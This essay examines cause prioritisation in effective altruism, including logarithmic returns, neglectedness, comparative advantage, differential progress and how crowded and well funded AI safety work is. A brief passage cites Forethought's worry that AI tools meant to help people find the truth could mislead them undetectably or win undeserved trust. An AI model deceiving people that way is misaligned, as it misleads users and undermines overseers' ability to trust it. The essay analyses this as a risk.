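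Suppose a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve. The first doubling of spending, from $1 million to $2 million, has a chance of ln 2/ln 1,000, or about 10%, of solving it. At the start, the doubling from $100 million to $200 million has the same chance of being the one that solves it, although it costs 100 times as much. If the first $100 million fails, only a tenfold range remains, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises to about 30%. But this assumes that $1 billion would certainly be enough, and a long run of failures should also make people doubt that.

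In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from a single problem to a whole field. He assumes that the field contains many problems, that their difficulties are spread over several factors of ten, and that harder problems don't tend to bring bigger benefits. Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending therefore brings the same benefit.

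He finds a similar pattern if people instead start with the best value for money, but returns diminish more slowly if they work on everything at once. In one of his simulations of this second case, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns would give.

### Can returns be logarithmic if the gold is heavy-tailed?

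The argument about fields also assumes that the benefits of solving different problems are "not too heavy-tailed". This can be consistent with the talk's claim that a few opportunities account for most of the value, because the talk's evidence concerns value per dollar, which can vary enormously through differences in cost alone. In the field with 30 equally valuable problems, the cheapest are 100 times as cost-effective as the most expensive.

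Heavy tails can produce logarithmic returns. If cost-effectiveness follows a power law, the amount of money donors could spend at a cost-effectiveness of q or better is proportional to q^(−α). If they take the best opportunities first, the value of the next dollar after they have spent E is proportional to E^(−1/α). With α = 1 this is 1/E, so the total value grows logarithmically with spending, and doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. With a thinner tail of α = 2, doubling the spending reduces the value of the next dollar by only 29%.

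If every health intervention in DCP3 could absorb the same amount of money, doubling the spending would reduce the value of the next dollar by 46% with the fitted alpha of 1.11, and by 32% if the true alpha is 1.8. So crowding matters more when the tail is heavier, and overestimating how heavy the tail is will also exaggerate the advantage of an uncrowded cause.

The clash is real when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Cotton-Barratt excludes such fields from his argument and suggests treating them as a single problem of unknown difficulty. In the valley of 100 sites, for example, if prospectors can see which site is best, the first dig yields 1,000 units and the second 10, a much steeper fall than logarithmic returns would give. If they can't tell the sites apart, every random dig has the same expected yield, 11.8 units, so returns don't diminish.

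Crowding counts against a cause only if the people who came earlier recognised the best opportunities and took them first. Cotton-Barratt says in the talk that recognising them is hard, so his advice to avoid crowded causes is probably weakest where value is hardest to measure.

### Objections to the three factors

An uncrowded cause may be uncrowded for a good reason. If every other funder were well informed and shared the searcher's values, they would move money between causes until an extra dollar did equal good in each. When workers are split between A and B in the best way, B has only a tenth as many workers as A, but a newcomer would do the same good in either. The formula gives the right answer because it includes scale, but someone who looked only at crowding would choose B. Even after allowing for scale and tractability, the searcher should worry that other funders have stayed away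 because they know something she doesn't.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, but it thinks they often do. One such reason, as Tomasik also argued, is that others have different values. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations. Asking why a cause gets little money may therefore be more useful than measuring exactly how little it gets.

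People can also count the same fact several times. A neglected disease scores well on neglectedness, on importance because it still kills so many people, and on tractability because nobody has tried the obvious treatments. People can avoid this by keeping to the precise definitions, where tractability means the effect of a proportional increase in work. But anyone who knows the factors this precisely can already work out how much good an extra dollar would do, and people who can estimate that directly, as with bednets, don't need the formula. The formula is useful when people can judge importance and neglectedness but have only a vague idea of tractability, and it works best if tractability doesn't vary much between causes.

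Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the tractability of most problems worth considering should fall within a 100-fold range. Kwa starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same chance. Kwa thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of even starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would solve nearly all of a problem ten times more tractable, but such opportunities are rare among causes that are also large and uncrowded.

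Kwa allows for several exceptions. Some problems may be impossible to solve, and nobody has a plan for others, such as teleportation. Returns can stay constant, as in clearing a pile of rubbish, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. They can also increase, as in an election, where votes don't change who wins until a candidate has enough of them. For such cases, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder have replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which *ITN framework* describes as how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of further work.

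Set-up costs make the logarithmic model unreliable in fields where hardly anybody has started. Replying to Kwa, Cotton-Barratt called the model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine, so the model would have rated the first few million dollars very highly. But going from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have vaccinated billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Early money can still be valuable if it attracts more, but much more was obviously coming anyway.

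Smaller fields can have the same difficulty. Another commenter on Kwa's post had looked into adapting to extreme heat and ruled it out for donors because they found no organisations to fund. Donors could perhaps pay for new organisations, but there is no reason to expect the first doublings of a tiny budget to follow the logarithmic pattern.

The most serious practical problem may be deciding where a cause begins and ends. Suppose somebody redefines B to include a neighbouring problem worth 99,900 units, which nobody works on or knows how to attack. B's scale rises 1,000-fold, and it still has ten workers. Its tractability should fall 1,000-fold, because those workers are solving the same small part of a much bigger problem. But an analyst who expects tractability to vary only 100-fold might lower it by only that much. B would then look ten times better than before, although an extra worker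 would achieve no more than before.

A similar mistake is to define the benefits broadly and the existing work narrowly. Wiser decisions by every government would be very valuable, and few people describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making". But civil servants, journalists and political scientists also work on the problem, so counting only the people who use that label makes it look far more neglected than it is. The formula is safest for comparing similar, well-defined problems, such as malaria and diabetes. For broad or speculative ones, it makes more sense to ask what an extra million dollars would pay for.

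### How a large funder uses the criteria

GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the organization chooses causes in global health and wellbeing. Where it can, it converts benefits into a common unit and tries to move money until an extra dollar does as much good in one cause as in any other. It uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness where estimating it directly would be too difficult or error-prone.

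Oehlsen compares preventing malaria in sub-Saharan Africa with treating childhood cancer in the United States. Seasonal malaria drugs cost about $5 to $6.50 per child per year, so a grant-maker would start with malaria and continue until the next dollar would save at least as many children if spent on cancer. The grant-maker might end up funding both, with far more going to malaria. No existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point, so even a very large donor has to think about marginal priority.

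*Strategic Cause Selection* explains that Coefficient Giving now gives importance significantly more weight and tractability somewhat less, because problems that look hopeless in year two can look tractable by year five. One example it gives is the funder's early support for the movement to build more housing in American cities, which later won major reforms. The formula weights the factors equally, but it is still reasonable to rely less on one that nobody can estimate well. Coefficient Giving has also found that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far, though it will fund crowded causes if they are important enough.

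Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. If doubling the research budget would prevent the same share of deaths from each disease, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research would prevent about 12 times as many deaths as an extra dollar for cancer research. Lead poisoning looks even more neglected. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, but got only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists until 2024, when Coefficient Giving launched a fund that spent $42 million in its first year. That comparison leaves out government spending, so lead may be less neglected than it looks, although Oehlsen considers it relatively neglected by public funders too.

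## Dividing the work among people and over time, with AI risk as the case

If everyone who compared causes at the margin acted alone, they would all choose the same cause. Cotton-Barratt says in the talk that he is excited that more people think this way every year, but that they need to learn to cooperate. Most of them value roughly the same things, so they can divide the work.

In Cotton-Barratt's example, Harry, Hermione and Ron have to do research, potion-making and wand work to get their gold. Hermione is the best at all three, but she can't do everything. Nobody else is good at research and Harry is "not so bad" at potions, so Hermione should do the research and leave the potions to him. Hermione has an absolute advantage at potions because she makes more of them in a day, but Harry has the comparative advantage because he gives up less by making them.

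We can leave Ron out and suppose that in a day Hermione can do 10 units of research or make 6 potions, while Harry can do 1 unit of research or make 5 potions. With Hermione on research and Harry on potions, they produce 10 units of research and 5 potions. If they swapped, they would make one more potion but do nine fewer units of research. Even if they needed six potions, they shouldn't swap, because Hermione could make the sixth in a sixth of her day and do more than 8 units of research in the rest.

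Hermione gives up about 1.7 units of research for each potion she makes, and Harry gives up 0.2. It is best for Hermione to do research and Harry to make potions as long as a potion is worth between 0.2 and 1.7 units of research. If it is worth less, Harry should do research too, even though he is bad at it, and if it is worth more, Hermione should also make potions. People therefore still need to know how valuable the tasks are. Someone may do more good at a hugely valuable task for which she has a modest talent than at the task she does best.

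Cotton-Barratt notes that markets normally push people towards their comparative advantage, but that people aiming at altruistic value can't count on this and have to work out their own. A great communicator who would be a mediocre technical researcher might help the researchers explain their work and attract better people. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* similarly advises that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on the top problem, and that a great economist shouldn't drop everything to become a biologist.

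Cotton-Barratt also applies the idea to organisations and, on what he calls "an even more speculative level", to generations. People today should take the challenges that come first, because someone who starts work in five years can't help with a problem that arrives next year. People today can also influence how many people will work on later challenges. Suppose a woman spends a year persuading two others to each do a year of equally good work in the 2040s. She contributes twice as much to problems that arrive after that as she would have by doing a year of the work herself, but she doesn't help with next year's problem.

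Dividing the work between generations is harder because they can't talk it over. Harry can tell Hermione that he is hopeless at research, but people today have to guess what people in 2050 will be good at and how many of them will care.

### Dynamite and the drill

The timing of technologies matters too. In the talk, miners can use dynamite, which gets a lot of gold out now but destroys some of it forever. They could also invent a drill that works about as fast without destroying any gold.

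Suppose a field holds 1,000 units. Dynamite and the drill each bring up 100 units a year, but dynamite also destroys another 100. Miners who get the drill first will eventually extract all 1,000. If they get dynamite first and the drill three years later, they will have extracted 300 units and destroyed 300 by the time they switch, so they will end up with 700. Yearly output during those three years is the same with either tool, so it would not show the loss.

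A safer technology has to be competitive as well as early, so it matters a lot that the drill is as fast as dynamite. Cotton-Barratt expects some miners to care only about getting gold quickly and to use whatever is most efficient. If dynamite brought up 150 units a year, they would switch to it no matter how early the drill had arrived.

Cotton-Barratt credits the argument to philosophers like Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the time. Bostrom's version, usually called differential progress, is to develop protective technologies and institutions before the dangerous technologies they guard against. He wanted wiser societies and better decision-making institutions to come before technologies that could threaten civilisation's long-run course. The argument assumes that one cares about the long term, since a miner who wants gold only in the next three years has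 no reason to prefer the drill.

The main objection is that nobody may be able to control the order, or even predict it. Companies and governments develop technologies for their own reasons, and a few altruists may have little influence. Cotton-Barratt later took up this problem in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which he wrote with Lizka Vaintrob for Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the effects of AI on society. The paper proposes speeding up AI applications that lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Examples include forecasting tools, automated negotiation, treaty verification and automated safety research.

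Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob concede that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades, and that the gain might be only a few weeks or months for the obviously profitable ones. But when AI is improving quickly, even a small gain could mean that a protective tool is ready before the danger it guards against arrives. They also prefer speeding up helpful tools to slowing development, because anyone can build such a tool without permission, while a delay can fail if a single developer carries on.

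Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists reasons this work might achieve little. Companies might have built the tool anyway, better AI might later reproduce the work with little effort, and new systems might make it obsolete. Some tools might also speed up AI in general. The paper suggests choosing tools that the market neglects, collecting good datasets (which outlast any one model), aiming for short boosts at crucial moments, and counting any general acceleration against a tool. These suggestions are reasonable, but a funder who wants to speed up a tool for a crucial moment still has to know when that moment will come.

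It can also be hard to tell helpful tools from dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob warn that better coordination tools could help a small clique take power and keep it. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden worry that AI tools meant to help people work out what is true could mislead them in ways nobody detects, or gain undeserved trust early and then be hard to dislodge.

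The same article applies comparative advantage over time. If AI will soon do most of the development work, people today should concentrate on work that more AI labour won't speed up much, such as recording researchers' discussions or collecting human judgements for later training. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes some of the tools Cotton-Barratt has in mind. One would show readers where a claim came from and how robust it is. He did roughly this by hand when he looked up the cost of saving a life on GiveWell's website.

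Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob think that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. They give reasons for a large share, but the 30% figure seems to be a judgement rather than a calculation.

### AI on four timescales

The 2016 talk has very little about AI beyond the comparison between the first book on superintelligence and the 101st. Cotton-Barratt said much more in a 2017 talk, *What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?* He asked his audience to assume that the long-term future matters enormously, that AI could transform it within decades, and that people can influence how AI transforms it. He then described four scenarios.

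| Years until transformative AI, counted from 2017 | What he thought worth doing |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Help people who already have influence, since there is no time to train for a new career |
| 10–25 | Build careers, networks and academic fields |
| 25–60 | Lay solid foundations for technical research and governance |
| More than 60 | Build broad institutions that will help later generations make good decisions |

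Cotton-Barratt advised against preparing only for the most likely scenario, because people may have more leverage in another. He used "leverage" to mean how much a year of work would affect the outcome if that scenario came about. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within ten years and a 50% chance that it arrives in 10 to 25 years. A year's work does 6 units of good if the first scenario happens, and 2 if the second does. Work aimed at the first is then worth 1.2 units on average, and work aimed at the second is worth 1. Once other people have taken the best opportunities in the first scenario and the 6 has dropped to 5, the two are equally valuable, and newcomers should divide their work between them. He therefore recommended that the community hold a portfolio of work across scenarios, while most individual projects keep one main scenario in mind.

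Cotton-Barratt said that most people lack the specialised skills for technical AI safety research and shouldn't quit their jobs to try it. They could give money or work on another part of the portfolio. He called the idea that anyone who accepts his assumptions should drop everything for AI safety a "cartoon view". He also warned against telling everybody that AI will definitely arrive in five years, because if it took 25, people would have stopped listening by the time it mattered.

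His shortest scenario ends in 2027. 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work by 2040, and possibly much sooner, which would fit one of his first two scenarios. Someone who started a degree in 2017 to prepare for the second could have a doctorate by now.

### How crowded is AI safety?

McAleese (2025) estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 400 people worked full-time in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If scale and tractability are held fixed, the formula's 1/W term implies that an extra worker in 2025 added about 36% as much as an extra worker in 2022 (400/1,100). The number of technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. If these are separate fields, an extra technical worker added half as much in 2025 as in 2022, and an extra policy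 worker added a fifth as much.

The drop may be smaller than that. McAleese's fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Projected back from 2025, those rates give roughly 570 people in 2022, which would make the marginal value in 2025 about half its 2022 level. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from the 2025 list being more complete, since organisations founded by 2022 employ nearly 300 of the non-technical staff in the 2025 table.

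McAleese found the organisations with an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, objected that this counts people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. It leaves out academics who don't use the label and many Chinese groups. The commenter put the Center's own technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's 10. The table also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese agreed with much of this.

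The omissions change the 36% figure only if they change the ratio between the field's sizes in the two years. If McAleese missed 1,000 people in both years, the field grew from 1,400 to 2,100, and one more worker is worth 67% as much as before. If he missed half the field in both years, the figure stays at 36%.

I have no comparable headcount for 2026.

80,000 Hours wrote in May that "only a few thousand people" work on making advanced AI go well. That figure covers more kinds of work than McAleese's count, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the field has grown.

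Funding for AI safety is growing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, compiles best guesses from public information, some of which may overlap. According to the bulletin, the grant-maker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. If money grows faster than the supply of good people, an extra donor matters less, but an extra researcher may matter more because there is more money to fund her work.

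Changed views about AI could easily outweigh the crowding. One more worker in 2025 would be worth as much as one more in 2022 if the catastrophe she might help prevent looked 2.75 times as likely, for example 11% instead of 4%.

Timing could matter even more. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for general-purpose, human-level AI has fallen since 2020 from 50 years away to five. If 400 people expect to have 50 years before such AI arrives, they can expect to do 20,000 years of work in total. If 1,100 people expect to have five years, they can expect to do only 5,500. An extra year of work is then about 3.6 times as large a share of the total, even though more people are working in the field. But a short deadline also makes some work useless, such as research that takes ten years to produce results, so tractability may fall too.

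### Why 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving prioritise AI

80,000 Hours now considers the large-scale dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It argues that the stakes could be existential, that few people work on these problems, and that people can still shape the laws and norms around AI. Its career guide gives AI a slightly smaller lead, with loss of control of AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics "nearly tied" in the top three places.

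The guide suggests that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as work on global health, partly because it gets under 1% as much investment. It also points out that cutting the chance of everyone dying by 1%, meaning a full percentage point, would be equivalent to saving 80 million people alive today. If the risk is 5%, cutting it by a hundredth, to 4.95%, would be equivalent to saving 4 million. Nobody knows how many people would need to work on AI risk to achieve either reduction. 80,000 Hours admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health.

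Coefficient Giving funds AI work alongside causes such as malaria and lead poisoning. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues that the field gets far too little money for the size of the risks, and encourages other donors to join. This is a claim about where additional money should go, so a donor could accept it and still think that most philanthropy should go to other causes. Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

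The 2016 talk probably had little to do with either position. 80,000 Hours first wrote about the importance of AI in 2013, added it to its list of pressing problems in 2014, and put it at the top in 2016, the year an AI system beat a leading human player at Go. Cotton-Barratt also recommends no cause in the talk. The older framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness mattered more, because it led people to look for big problems that others had overlooked.

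But the framework can't explain why 80,000 Hours has since concentrated even more on AI, because a field scores worse on neglectedness as it grows. AI progress is a better explanation. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) cites the speed of recent progress and a chance to influence artificial general intelligence (AGI) before laws and norms settle. 80,000 Hours also replaced its 2022 article on AI risk, which made a mostly theoretical case, with one that draws on recent evidence from AI systems.

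### Good prioritisation or a gold rush?

Cotton-Barratt ended the 2016 talk by warning against a gold rush, in which people chase something that turns out to have little value. Effective altruism has since shifted a long way towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that AI got about $29 million, or 86%, of the roughly $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated in 2025. Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, describes a community divided between AI safety and everything else.

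A large enough problem can keep many people usefully busy, so the number of people drawn to AI risk doesn't prove that too many are working on it. Those who defend this focus can point out that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making AI more powerful, while 80,000 Hours' upper estimate for research on keeping it under control is about $1 billion. If the danger is anywhere near as large as they think, the field is still tiny relative to the problem.

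The best reason to worry is that people who work on AI risk disagree radically about what needs doing and may not find out for years whether they helped, whereas people who distribute bednets can count deaths. A community like that can easily talk itself into a mistake, especially if newcomers get their reasons from the same few organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) calls the organisation's focus on AI "a significant bet" and says that AI might plateau or its risks might prove lower than expected, in which case factory farming or global health might be more promising.

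Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024) accuses the movement of advertising itself with charities for the global poor and then moving on to AI doom. This complaint about honesty is fair if recruiters hid their plans. But it doesn't tell a donor which cause does the most good, because people who follow the evidence should expect to change causes sometimes.

People also disagree about whether AI makes other work pointless. The EA Forum post *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* rejects any general rule that dismisses every other cause. A commenter replied that the post had set aside the most important argument, that AI is a big deal and people should work on making it go well. Both can be right, since malaria nets still save lives in a world with advanced AI, and a donor still has to ask whether her next dollar would do more good spent on nets or on AI safety.

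MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wants the movement to take on neglected questions, such as the welfare of AI systems, their character and their powers of persuasion, rather than abandon AI or stick to traditional AI safety. This fits Cotton-Barratt's advice about crowded sites. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, but only tens work directly on preventing people from using it to concentrate power. Anyone drawn to the second problem still has reason to ask why so few people work on it, because 80,000 Hours says that it may look less pressing once more people have studied it.
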